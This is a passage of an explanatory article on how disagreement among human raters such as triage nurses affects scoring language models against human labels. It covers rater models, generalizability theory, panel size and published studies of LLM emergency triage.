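| 2 | 2 | 3 | 31 | 2 | 52% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 96 | 2 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 96 | 2 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 64 | 3 | 6% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 64 | 3 | 6% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 249 | 3 | 4% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 241 | 3 | 0.4% |

The majority vote puts 382 patients in level 2 and 618 in level 3. Of the 618, nurse C put 249 (40%) in level 2, whereas nurses A and B each put 64 (10%) there. Her tendency to choose level 2 is therefore visible after the first count. Of the 382, A and B each put 75% in level 2, and C put 92%.

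Now take a patient whom A and C put in level 2 and B put in level 3. The first round gives:

level 2: 0.382 × 0.749 × 0.251 × 0.919 = 0.066

level 3: 0.618 × 0.104 × 0.896 × 0.403 = 0.023

probability of level 2 = 0.066 / (0.066 + 0.023) = 74%

The second round lowers this to 67%, and later rounds lower it further in smaller and smaller steps. (Dawid and Skene call the algorithm slow but sure.) The estimates settle when level 2 has a prevalence of 25%, A and B are right 80% of the time at either level, and C chooses level 2 for 90% of true level 2 patients and 50% of true level 3 patients. For the same patient, the products are now:

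level 2: 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036

level 3: 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.060

The probability of level 2 is 0.036 / 0.096 = 37.5%, so the inferred label is level 3, although two of the three nurses chose level 2. A's and B's answers cancel each other out. C's answer is only weak evidence for level 2, because she often chooses level 2 for level 3 patients too, and it doesn't outweigh level 3 being three times as common.

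If these final rates are the true ones, the model's labels are correct for 880 patients and the majority vote's for 832. But the model puts 90 of the 250 true level 2 patients in level 3, while the majority vote puts 18 there. An evaluator who counts under-triage as twice as bad as over-triage should prefer level 2 whenever its probability exceeds one third, which here gives the same labels as the majority vote. The probabilities are therefore more useful than the single most likely label, and an evaluator can score an AI system against them directly.

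### What three raters can establish

Walter and Irwig (1988) apply the same kind of model to real readings in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Three experienced radiologists looked for thickening of the lung lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. By majority vote, 4.5% of the men had it, while the model's estimate was 5.4%.

| Share of true cases missed | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
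|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the majority | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Estimated by the model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |

The majority vote probably overstates the readers' accuracy, because each reader's own vote helps set the reference answer and a man whose disease two readers missed counts as healthy. However, the model's estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

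Reader 2 looks the least accurate by both methods. Walter and Irwig point out that he may instead have used different criteria, and that the results would also fit if readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes. Data from three readers can't distinguish between these explanations. With two classes, the model has to estimate seven numbers (a prevalence and two error rates per reader), and the eight possible patterns of answers provide seven independent counts. The model can then usually fit the data perfectly, whether or not its assumptions hold. With four readers, it estimates nine numbers from fifteen counts, which leaves six spare counts for testing the fit. With only two readers, there are five numbers and three counts, so an evaluator would have to assume some of the error rates.

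### A consistent minority

The model's most serious weakness for triage is that it assumes each case has one true class. Suppose ten nurses rate 200 patients. All ten put 60 patients in level 2 and 90 in level 3. The other 50 patients are stable but in a lot of pain. Seven nurses always put these patients in level 3, and three always put them in level 2 because they think relieving pain deserves more priority.

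With two classes, the Dawid–Skene model assigns all 50 patients to level 3 with near certainty. It then estimates that each of the three nurses over-triages 50 of 140 level 3 patients, an error rate of 36%, while the other seven make no errors. The three nurses were consistent and misread nothing, but the model can only treat a rating that differs from the inferred class as an error.

If five more nurses who share the minority's view join the panel, the inferred class of the same 50 patients changes to level 2. The original seven now appear to under-triage 50 of 110 level 2 patients, or 45%, although none of them changed an answer. An AI system scored against these labels would gain or lose 50 matches in 200 because of who was on the panel.

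An evaluator can detect the problem by checking whether raters disagree with the inferred class on the same patients. If the three nurses made independent errors 36% of the time, all three would choose level 2 for only about six of the 140 patients, but they did so for 50. Adding a third hidden class would remove the misfit, but that class would be "stable patients in pain", which isn't a triage level. Neither this check nor a retest can show whether the nurses share a value or a wrongly learned rule.

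Professional groups can differ in this way too. In *Mind the gap*, surgeons and anaesthesiologists graded how ill 684 patients were before an operation. Surgeons put 69% of them in the two healthiest classes, anaesthesiologists 47%, and an interdisciplinary board 57%. The board agreed with the anaesthesiologists on 63% of patients and with the surgeons on 52%. A Dawid–Skene model fitted to a panel made up mostly of one profession would tend to count the other profession's habits as errors.

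### Splitting the variation

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, does not need a true class. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, describes it as a statistical theory of the many sources of error in measuring behaviour. Classical test theory puts everything except the true score into a single error term. Generalizability theory divides that term according to where the variation comes from:

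rating = overall average + case + rater + rater-by-case + occasion + momentary noise

Each part has its own variance, and each needs a particular design to estimate it.

| Part | Example in triage | Design that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Chest pain gets more urgent ratings than a sprain | Several nurses rate the same cases |
| Rater | One nurse gives more urgent ratings on average | The same nurses all rate the same set of cases |
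| Rater-by-case | One nurse rates feverish infants as more urgent than her colleagues do | The same nurses rate the same cases again |
| Occasion | The whole panel gives more urgent ratings after a training day | The panel rates the same cases on several occasions |
| Momentary noise | A nurse misreads a pulse | The same nurses rate the same cases again |

Hospital records usually fit none of these designs, because only one nurse triages each patient. If patients reach nurses at random, the records can show that one nurse gives more urgent ratings than another. They can't separate differences between patients from rater-by-case differences or noise.

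When each nurse rates each case only once, the ratings mix rater-by-case differences with momentary noise, as in the residual of the Norwegian RETTS-p study. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, shows that the two variances then appear only as a sum, so adding nurses or cases can't separate them.

A second round separates them because a stable habit returns and a slip usually doesn't. If the average rating is the same in both rounds, then:

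variance of momentary noise = average squared change / 2

The average squared change between a nurse's two ratings of the same case is divided by two because both ratings contain noise. Suppose nurses change 30% of their ratings by one level and repeat the rest. The average squared change is 0.30, so the noise variance is 0.15. If the residual variance from a single round was 0.25, the rater-by-case variance is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10.

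Even then, "noise" includes anything that lasts only for one session, such as a nurse's extra concern about fevers on the day after she missed a case of meningitis. Separating this from slips would require her to rate the same cases twice within the session, when she would probably remember her answers. If she is instead more cautious with every patient that day, a design with many cases per session can detect this as a rater-by-occasion difference.

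Once an evaluator has the variances, they can predict how reliable a different set of labels would be:

reliability = case / (case + rater-by-case / nurses + noise / (nurses × repeats))

The formula leaves out each nurse's average strictness because it doesn't affect how she ranks the cases. If exact triage levels matter, the denominator should also include the variance between raters divided by the number of nurses. With a case variance of 0.60 and the figures above, the results depend on whose judgement the label should represent. If it should represent a nurse's own settled view, her rater-by-case differences count as signal rather than error.

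| Labels for each case | Reliability as a measure of the average nurse's view | Reliability as a measure of this nurse's own view |
|---|---|---|
| One nurse, once | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| One nurse, five times | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Five nurses, once each | 0.92 | |

The values in the first column can't exceed 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86, however often one nurse repeats her ratings, because repeats don't remove the effect of her personal habits.

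### Models that keep disagreement

Generalizability theory measures how much raters differ on particular cases but doesn't predict how a given nurse will rate the next patient. That requires a model that learns about individual nurses. The simplest kind gives each case a position on a continuous scale of urgency and each nurse her own cut-offs between levels. As the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains, this keeps a nurse's way of using the scale from distorting the estimate for the case. An over-triager like nurse C has low cut-offs, so she tends to assign more urgent levels. On a five-level scale, this model needs only four numbers per nurse, while a full Dawid–Skene table has 20 free ones. But a nurse's cut-offs are the same for every patient, so they can't describe someone who is cautious with infants and relaxed about injuries.

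More flexible models learn a list of numbers for each rater and combine it with the content of the case to predict her answer. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) uses learned representations of this kind. VALUEPRISM's four weights per physician are similar, but each weight has a name. Such a model could predict level 2 for the three nurses who prioritise pain and level 3 for their colleagues, without treating the three as inaccurate. It needs enough answers from each rater and a persistent identifier for each, which many published datasets omit.

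Another approach is to group raters. Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, warn that models with one correct answer underrate people who hold a reasonable minority view. They bundle several questions into one task and treat people with similar sets of answers as a group. Their model then assumes:

expected size of a person's group = that person's reliability × the task's clarity

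If the 50 patients in pain form one task, the ten nurses split into groups of seven and three. Someone who answered at random would match almost nobody over 50 patients and so would be in a group of one. The model therefore separates a small school of thought from random answers more clearly than Dawid–Skene error rates do. The three nurses still get less credit than the seven because the model measures reliability by agreement with many others. A single nurse with a considered view would also be in a group of one. Tian and Zhu acknowledge that their assumption fails when most people make the same mistake.

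People can also disagree about different cases for different reasons. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) criticises quality-control methods that attribute disagreement only to difficulty, and models subjectivity separately. Whether a heart tracing shows a faint abnormality is difficult to judge but has a correct answer, whereas the decision to tag a casualty as expectant is partly subjective.

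If the raters are anonymous, an evaluator can still estimate the distribution of answers for each case. The raw shares from a few raters are usually too extreme, so a common method is to start from the pattern across all cases and update it with the answers to each one. This starting pattern is often a Dirichlet distribution, which works like adding a few imaginary votes to each case. Suppose the pattern is worth two votes for level 3 and one for level 2. Three real votes for level 3 then give an estimated share of (3 + 2) / (3 + 3) = 83% instead of 100%. A system that predicts these shares includes the minority's answers, but it doesn't show which nurses gave them.

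### How many raters and cases a comparison needs

Datasets for training and testing AI systems commonly have three to five labels per case. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is enough. They fitted simulated populations of raters to real datasets, mostly of online comments rated for qualities such as toxicity. They then simulated one system whose answers followed the human distribution exactly and another with slightly distorted answers, and checked how often a statistical test identified the better system.

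For many common metrics, 5–10 responses per case were too few. Using mean absolute error (the average distance between the system's mean rating and the human mean rating) and 1,000 cases, the test needed at least 25 raters per case. For a fixed total number of responses, it could be worth collecting as many as 100 responses per case. These figures apply to small differences between systems, and larger differences would need fewer responses.

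*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to categories, which are closer to triage levels. In each of five datasets, a total of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough for at least one metric, nearly always with more than ten raters per case. Metrics that compare whole distributions benefited most from more raters.

Both studies simulated each case's labels as if they came from a new group of people. In practice, the same raters label many cases and bring the same habits to each. If the variance between nurses in average strictness is 0.05, the average strictness of a five-nurse panel has a standard deviation of √(0.05 / 5) = 0.10 of a level. Having the same panel rate more cases does not reduce this. If each of 1,000 cases had its own five nurses, the standard deviation of average strictness across all the nurses would be √(0.05 / 5,000) = 0.003. A simulation that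 uses new raters for every case therefore makes a dataset look more informative than it is.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They repeatedly drew cases and raters from real datasets, either choosing raters separately for each case or keeping the same raters across cases. One dataset, DICES, has 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters judged for safety. In another, on toxic comments, each group of raters judged a batch of 20 comments. The researchers again compared a system that matched the human answers with a worse one, this time made by randomly altering 30% of the answers. The table gives the smallest number of labels, among those tested, that separated the two systems at the usual 5% significance level, and the number of ratings per case that worked best.

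| Dataset and metric | Raters chosen separately for each case | Same raters kept across cases |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 labels, 40 per case | 1,000 labels, 100 per case |
| DICES, accuracy against the most common answer | 5,000 labels, 40 per case | 5,000 labels, 40 per case |
| Toxic comments, mean absolute error | 500 labels, 9 per case | 1,000 labels, 20 per case |
| Toxic comments, accuracy against the most common answer | 500 labels, 1 per case | 2,500 labels, 1 per case |

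Keeping track of raters increased the number of labels needed or weakened the result in every row. The second row's label total doesn't show this because the researchers tested only certain totals, but the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. When they altered only 20% of the answers and kept the same raters across DICES conversations, even 50,000 labels weren't enough to distinguish the systems by accuracy.

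The best number of ratings per case is less certain than the general effect. The toxic comments had only about five ratings each, so the simulation reached 20 by drawing the same people's answers repeatedly. Cutting DICES to five raters made its results resemble those for the toxic comments, which suggests that the small pool of raters explains part of the difference between the datasets.

The design in the first row is also risky for triage evaluation, because a thousand labels at 100 per case cover only ten cases. That was enough to detect a system whose mistakes were scattered at random, but it couldn't reveal one that fails only on rare presentations such as anaphylaxis.

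*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a different conclusion about how to allocate ratings. It simulated pairs of studies that rank AI systems by human ratings, and measured how often both studies gave the same ranking. Rating each document once consistently produced matching rankings more often than rating half as many documents twice. The data had only three ratings per document, so the simulations couldn't test large panels.

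The results are easier to reconcile once the metrics are separated. If the score is a simple average over individual labels, such as the share of nurses' ratings that a system matches, its sampling variance when each case has its own raters is:

variation between cases / cases + variation within cases / (cases × raters per case)

For a fixed number of labels, spreading them over more cases makes the score more precise, because the variance between cases is averaged over more cases while the contribution from variance within cases stays the same. Suppose a system matches 80% of labels, and the variance of 0.16 divides into 0.06 between cases and 0.10 within them. One label on each of 1,000 cases gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, while ten labels on each of 100 cases give 2.6. But if the score compares the system with the panel's average or its spread of opinion, one label per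 case provides almost no information about the target, and additional raters are worth their cost.

None of these studies tested how many times the same person should rate the same case. Two rounds are enough to separate habits from noise, and the second round can be small. If ten nurses each rate 50 cases again and change about 22% of their answers, as the Brazilian nurses seem to have done, the standard error of the group's rate of change is about two percentage points, or slightly more if some nurses are much steadier than others. For any one nurse, 50 repeats give a standard error of six points. Reducing that to two would take about 430 repeats, so a precise ceiling for a personal model requires far more repeats from each nurse than one for a group model.

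## Language models scored against human triage

Tests of language models on triage rarely have the ten or more ratings per case that were needed in those simulations. Researchers usually take cases from hospital records and treat the triage level that one nurse or physician entered as the correct answer. One label per patient can't show how often the hospital's clinicians would agree with each other, so some researchers compare the model's score with a figure for human agreement from other hospitals.

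### One recorded label per patient

In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) compared the models' ESI levels with nurses', using the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department in the winter of 2023–24. Quadratic weighted κ ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The highest κ, which Benning and colleagues describe as approaching reported human reliability, came from a prompt that took the model through triage step by step.

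In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the triage level a nurse at Bordeaux University Hospital would record. They fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter language model, on half of 144,888 visits and tested it on the other half. Its quadratic κ with the nurses' levels was 0.718. They cite published human agreement of 0.61 to 0.81 for the ESI and the Manchester system, and conclude that the model reproduces recorded levels about as reliably as human experts agree with each other.

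Other researchers compare the score with a fixed threshold. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 39,375 patients whom 25 physicians had triaged at a hospital in Thessaloniki. κ ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, and they stress that no model achieved "strong agreement", which they define as κ above 0.80. That threshold may be almost out of reach, because if two of the physicians would agree at κ = 0.65, as the Dutch nurses did in live triage of children, no model could score above √0.65 = 0.81 against one of them.

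### Why a borrowed figure is not a ceiling

The human range cited for Bordeaux comes from different scales, nurses and patients. The effect of the patients alone can be large. When a model and the nurses use each level about equally often, quadratic κ is roughly:

κ = 1 − average squared miss / (2 × variance of the levels)

A "miss" is the number of levels between the model's answer and the nurse's. Guerra-Adames and colleagues excluded level 1 patients because staff often send them straight to resuscitation without recording a level. The remaining patients' levels have a variance of 0.684, so a κ of 0.718 implies an average squared miss of 0.386. The table shows the κ that the same average squared miss would produce with other mixes of patients.

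| Patients | Variance of the levels | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers at all five levels | 2.000 | 0.90 |
| Bordeaux, without level 1 | 0.684 | 0.72 |
| A Boston hospital, all emergency visits | 0.501 | 0.61 |
| The same hospital, visits selected for the Bordeaux method | 0.448 | 0.57 |

κ ranges from 0.57 to 0.90 across the rows, a wider spread than the human range, although the average miss is the same in every row. Published results show the same pattern. Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 1,000 cases, 200 at each level, and reported a κ of 0.90 in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*. That κ implies about the same average miss as the Bordeaux model's. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues repeated their training on the Boston visits in the last row, κ was only 0.60, but the implied average squared miss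 was 0.36, slightly smaller than in Bordeaux.

A consistent model can agree with a nurse more closely than another nurse does, so agreement between nurses is not a ceiling for the model, even when measured in the right department. If the borrowed range of 0.61 to 0.81 applied to Bordeaux, the ceiling would be the square root of those values, between 0.78 and 0.90. The Bordeaux model's 0.718 and the best German result of 0.747 are both below 0.78. The Bordeaux model would be at its limit only if two local nurses agreed with each other at about 0.718² = 0.52.

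The Bordeaux model's inputs also included how full the department was and the triage nurse's sex, experience and training. It could therefore score higher by learning the nurses' habits, without any more information about the patients.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested tools meant for patients to use before they reach hospital. A tool that relied on GPT-5.2 matched the recorded ESI level for 57.5% of 10,030 Boston patients. Unlike the tool, the nurses had seen the patients and their vital signs. The tool gave 67% of level 1 patients a less urgent level, and some of those patients may have looked far sicker than they seemed from their notes. All 10,030 were later admitted and only 43 were level 4 or 5, so the test can't show whether the tool recognises people who could safely stay at home.

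### People and models on the same cases

Two recent studies did ask clinicians to judge the same cases as the models, and they reached opposite results.

Albalawi and colleagues had two experienced emergency nurses rate 50 of their 1,000 cases without seeing the recorded triage levels. The nurses' κ with each other was 0.842, and GPT-5.2's κ was 0.850 with one nurse and 0.866 with the other. These differences mean little with only 50 cases. If the κ values behave like correlations, a κ of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.91.

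The cases are a bigger problem. Each combined a real patient's data with an invented conversation with a nurse, which GPT-4.1 wrote from a prompt that included the correct level. The prompt also described how patients at each level behave and required shorter conversations for levels 1 and 2. For example, a level 1 patient might be unconscious, with a bystander answering, while a level 5 patient mainly wants reassurance. In a check of 50 conversations, every clinical detail came from the patient's data or reworded it. Yet adding the conversations raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 42% to 71% overall, and from 9.5% to 93% at level 1. The most likely explanation is that the conversations revealed the correct level, which would also have helped the two nurses agree.

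The second study, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), showed triage conversations to models and clinicians in five stages. At each stage, they could choose an ESI level or wait for more of the conversation. On 50 simulated conversations, three clinicians agreed with the correct levels at κ = 0.89, 0.93 and 0.94. The best of six models reached 0.295.

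Part of the gap arose because the clinicians usually waited longer. But in the larger set of 425 simulated conversations, the models generally did no better with the full conversation than with its first four turns, which cover the patient's main complaint. They scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the same patients' data as a completed record. They also agreed with one another more than with the correct levels, so a model's agreement with other models would be a misleading substitute for its agreement with people. These conversations were also generated from cases with known levels, so the clinicians' high scores may not carry over to real patients. Srirag and colleagues likewise found that models did not improve beyond the early turns in 50 conversations written by clinicians.

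Some benchmarks include no human comparison. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 135 decisions. Each decision had a single reference answer, which was either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. The reference answer was to ask for more information in 37 decisions. The best model did so in ten of these, and another model, Jev, in only three. When asked separately whether it had enough information, Jev flagged 36 of the 37 as needing more, but also 54 of the other 98. Clinicians may well disagree about how much information is enough, so a single reference answer per decision can't show which of those 54 flags were reasonable.

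| Study | Source of the label | Human yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benning and colleagues | Triage nurse's record | Reliability reported elsewhere | κ 0.18–0.75 |
| Guerra-Adames and colleagues | Triage nurse's record | κ 0.61–0.81 from other studies | κ 0.72 |
| Nedos and colleagues | Triage physician's record | Fixed threshold of 0.80 | κ 0.18–0.47 |
| Heerschap and colleagues | Triage nurse's record | None for triage levels | 57.5% exact matches |
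| Albalawi and colleagues | Triage nurse's record | Two nurses, same 50 cases | κ 0.85 and 0.87 with the nurses |
| Srirag and colleagues | Level of the source case | Three clinicians, same 50 cases | κ 0.01–0.30 |

### A fair comparison

A fair test would give several nurses and the model the same information about the same patients, sampled from the department where the model would work. The nurses would rate the patients independently, then rate some of the patients again weeks later. The model would rate every patient several times. Researchers could then compare both the model's ratings and each nurse's ratings with the average of that nurse's colleagues.

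Earlier studies used parts of this design. *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors* (2024) compared models, untrained doctors and trained staff on triage. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, a Korean study, two emergency physicians re-rated 50 patients without seeing the nurse's level, and a third settled their disagreements. Checking even 50 labels this way gives a local estimate of reliability if the researchers publish the two physicians' separate ratings as well as the final ones.

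With repeated ratings, an evaluator can work out why a model falls short. Suppose two nurses' ratings correlate at 0.71, two runs of the model correlate at 0.90, and one run of the model correlates with a nurse at 0.71. The model agrees with a nurse as well as another nurse does, but its highest possible correlation with a nurse is √0.71 = 0.84. Averaging many runs would remove the model's own inconsistency and raise its correlation with a nurse to 0.71/√0.90 = 0.75. The gap between 0.75 and 0.84 comes from patients whom the model consistently ranks differently from the average nurse. A developer can work on that gap, but not on the gap between 0.84 and 1, which comes from noise in the nurses' ratings.

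### How consistent the models are

Early tests found a lot of variation between runs. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, and Diagnostic Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT)* (Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 391 written casualty cases under START, with nine prompts run ten times each. Repeating the same prompt accounted for 14.0% of the variation in its answers, and changing the prompt for 4.1%. A companion study of the Canadian scale, *Repeatability, reproducibility, and diagnostic accuracy of a commercial large language model (ChatGPT)* (Franc, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), used 61 written patient cases and six prompts run 30 times each, and found that repeating a prompt accounted for 21.0% of the variation.

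If these percentages are shares of variance, the model's reliability with a fixed prompt was about 0.86 under START and 0.79 under the Canadian scale. Its inconsistency would have lowered its highest possible correlation with the correct answers by only 7% and 11%. Its actual accuracy was much worse, at 61.4% and 47.5%, mainly because it over-triaged 33.6% of the START casualties and 38.7% of the Canadian patients. Taking the most common of many answers would not have corrected a steady tendency to over-triage.

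The model was also not clearly less consistent than people. In the Norwegian study of written cases, 18% of the variance in nurses' ratings was residual, a mixture of slips and lasting differences between nurses. The scales and cases differed, so a direct comparison would require clinicians to rate the same written cases as the model, repeatedly.

Newer models still vary in their answers to the same case, and the amount depends on the model and the task. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models each judged 50 written cases three times, and all three answers matched in 78% to 96% of cases. The paper also reports a κ of 0.99 between human raters, but this appears to measure how similarly they classified the models' replies, which is much easier than triaging the patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose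 large language models* compared two rounds of answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. Weighted κ between rounds for the triage level was 0.86 for ChatGPT-5.5, 0.77 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.69 for Grok 4.1. Benning and colleagues used real patients' records and found substantial variation in 23% of cases.

Repeating an identical prompt can also make a model look more consistent than it would be in use. When You and colleagues repeated their question about whether Jev had enough information, one or two of its 135 answers changed, depending on the answer format, compared with 15 or 17 when they reworded the question. Hospital staff will describe similar patients in different words, so a test should include rewording as well as repetition.

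A model can be consistent without being accurate. Heerschap and colleagues compared the GPT-5.2 tool with one that used a statistical model to choose the ESI level. They ran each tool 20 times on each of 40 cases. The statistical tool gave the same level every time for a given case, while the GPT-5.2 tool gave its most common level in 85% of runs on average. But on the 10,030 recorded patients, the statistical tool matched 42.8% of the nurses' levels, compared with 57.5% for the GPT-5.2 tool. It also under-triaged 29.8% of patients, compared with 13.1%. The statistical tool did worse despite having an advantage, since the researchers had fitted it to those same patients.

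Turning off sampling, the random element in how a language model chooses words, can make the model more repeatable. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested this with three models that judged whether summaries were faithful to their source. Accuracy against human labels fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an ordinary single run, while a majority vote over three ordinary runs raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points. A model's answer with sampling off is not always its most common answer, so a vote is the better way to reduce inconsistency when several runs are practical.

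### Sex disparities in the recorded labels

A model that agrees well with nurses may also have learned their biases. Guerra-Adames and colleagues therefore used the Bordeaux model to study bias in the nurses' labels. They excluded patients with sex-specific conditions, changed the recorded sex in each remaining record, and had a second language model rewrite the notes to match. They then compared the Bordeaux model's predictions for the original and altered records.

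The prediction changed for 8.4% of patients. Most of these changes offset each other, but the female version received the less urgent level 1.1 percentage points more often than the male version did (confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). In Boston, predictions changed for 28% of patients, and the net difference was 2.2 points. The Boston model was sensitive to edits that should have made no clinical difference, and repeating the original prompt would not have revealed this.

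A disparity of this size would barely change an alignment score. If 1.1% of the Bordeaux predictions moved one level further from the nurses' levels, κ would fall by less than 0.01. Removing the disparity doesn't necessarily lower the score. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained the Boston model without any mention of sex, the gap between men's and women's average predicted levels almost vanished, and κ rose from 0.603 to 0.627.

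It's less certain that the disparity came from the nurses. In Bordeaux it appeared mainly for patients whom female nurses had triaged, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned a real pattern in the records. But editing can also distort the results. In another test, they removed the recorded sex and changed only the wording of the notes. Predictions became more urgent on balance both when men were rewritten as women (by 10 points) and when women were rewritten as men (by 12). A patient's sex can't explain a shift in the same direction in both cases, so the rewriting or the missing entry must have caused it. The main test showed no such common shift, but its net effect was only about a tenth as large.

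Guerra-Adames and colleagues say their results don't establish how nurses behave with patients. They propose that clinicians re-triage the original and altered notes without knowing about the change. If some clinicians also rated unaltered notes twice, researchers could check whether any difference between ratings of the two versions exceeded the clinicians' ordinary inconsistency.

### When the model may be right

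A system that judges urgency better than the nurses can have a lower alignment score than one that copies their mistakes. If the nurses assign level 3 to patients with early sepsis and the better system correctly assigns level 2, the evaluation will count each correction as over-triage.

Models already outperform physicians on some related tasks. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) describes a 2026 study in *Science* that compared an OpenAI o1 model with physicians on 76 cases from a Boston emergency department. Two doctors graded the assessments without knowing which came from the model. The model matched or beat the physicians at all three stages of the visit, and its lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available.

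However, the study tested diagnosis, and a better diagnosis does not always lead to a better triage level. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that the result does not mean deploying the model would improve care. When a model and a nurse disagree, evaluators could find out which answer is better by showing both to clinicians who don't know the source of each, and by checking what happened to the patients.

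### Using only cases with set answers

*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) avoids contested labels. Its 87 patient descriptions come from training materials for START and its version for children, and each description has a set answer. The researchers wanted realistic ethical decisions without relying on crowdworkers, who often disagree on labels.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with several versions of the instructions. All except Mistral-7B consistently beat random guessing. Telling a model to follow utilitarian or duty-based principles either made no difference or lowered its accuracy, and models did best with neutral descriptions of the categories. This makes sense if the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can apply START, since the protocol already settles the ethical question of who should be treated first.

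When a case has a clear, set answer, expert disagreement can't excuse a model's mistake, so such cases are a useful minimum test. But a high score on them is little evidence of how a model would handle the expectant casualty that the responders in the virtual bombing disagreed about.

Some of the answers are also less clear than they look. One case is a drunk 21-year-old with a deformed arm who is shouting that it hurts. The set answer is green, which START gives to people who can walk, but the description doesn't say whether he can. Another man has stopped breathing and is tagged black, although START requires the responder to open his airway first and the description doesn't say that anyone has. A reader can guess what the trainers intended, but a model that answers differently may have applied the rules more strictly. Asking several trained responders to tag all 87 cases would show which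 answers are clear.

Kirch and colleagues also separate "overcaring" errors, which give a patient too many resources, from "undercaring" ones, which give too few. The commercial models made mostly overcaring errors and the open models mostly undercaring ones. Kirch and colleagues consider undercaring arguably the more serious error and infer that the commercial models' choices are more ethical. That ranking is a value judgement. Overcaring for one casualty can leave another untreated, so clinicians can reasonably differ over how many overcaring errors they would accept to prevent one undercaring error.

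## Separating value disagreement from error

How many false alarms a clinician would accept to prevent one missed emergency can be written as a number, k. Suppose she thinks a patient has a probability p of needing emergency care, and she counts a missed emergency as k times worse than a false alarm. Calling the patient urgent has an expected cost of 1 − p, because she may be raising a false alarm. Not doing so has an expected cost of p × k. She should therefore call the patient urgent when p × k is larger than 1 − p, which means when:

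p > 1 / (1 + k)

Three invented clinicians read the same notes.

| Clinician | k | Threshold | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 20 | 4.8% | 10% | Urgent |
| Brown | 5 | 16.7% | 10% | Not urgent |
| Clark | 20 | 4.8% | 3% | Not urgent |

Adams and Brown agree about the patient's risk but disagree about how bad a missed emergency is, which is a value disagreement. Adams and Clark have the same values but disagree about the risk, so at least one of them has misjudged it. If Adams supplies the reference label, an alignment score counts Brown's and Clark's labels as wrong in the same way.

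More decisions would not separate a clinician's estimate of the odds from the weight they give to missing an emergency. The rule above is the same as calling a patient urgent when the odds of an emergency, multiplied by k, exceed 1. Adams puts the odds at 1 to 9 and has a k of 20, which gives 1/9 × 20 ≈ 2.2. Suppose a colleague always thinks the odds are four times as high as Adams does, but has a k of only 5. His product is 4/9 × 5, also about 2.2, and the two products match for every other patient too. They would always make the same decisions, even though the colleague thinks emergencies are more likely and Adams is more concerned about missing one. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, make the general point that different losses can explain the same choice if the beliefs also differ. An evaluator therefore needs information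 besides the decisions, and there are several ways to get it.

### Repeating the question

The easiest test is to ask each person to judge the same case again later. This can catch slips, but not mistakes the person makes every time. Clark may always underestimate this kind of risk, and her answers would then be as consistent as Brown's.

Giving different answers to the same case isn't always a mistake either. If Brown put the risk at 16%, just below his threshold of 16.7%, a slight increase in his estimate would reverse his decision, even though his values and his reading of the notes were sound.

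### Supplying facts or training

Suppose an evaluator tells all three clinicians that 10% of similar patients turn out to need emergency care. Clark should change her answer and Brown should not. When a trustworthy risk figure exists, sharing it distinguishes Clark from Brown better than any number of retests.

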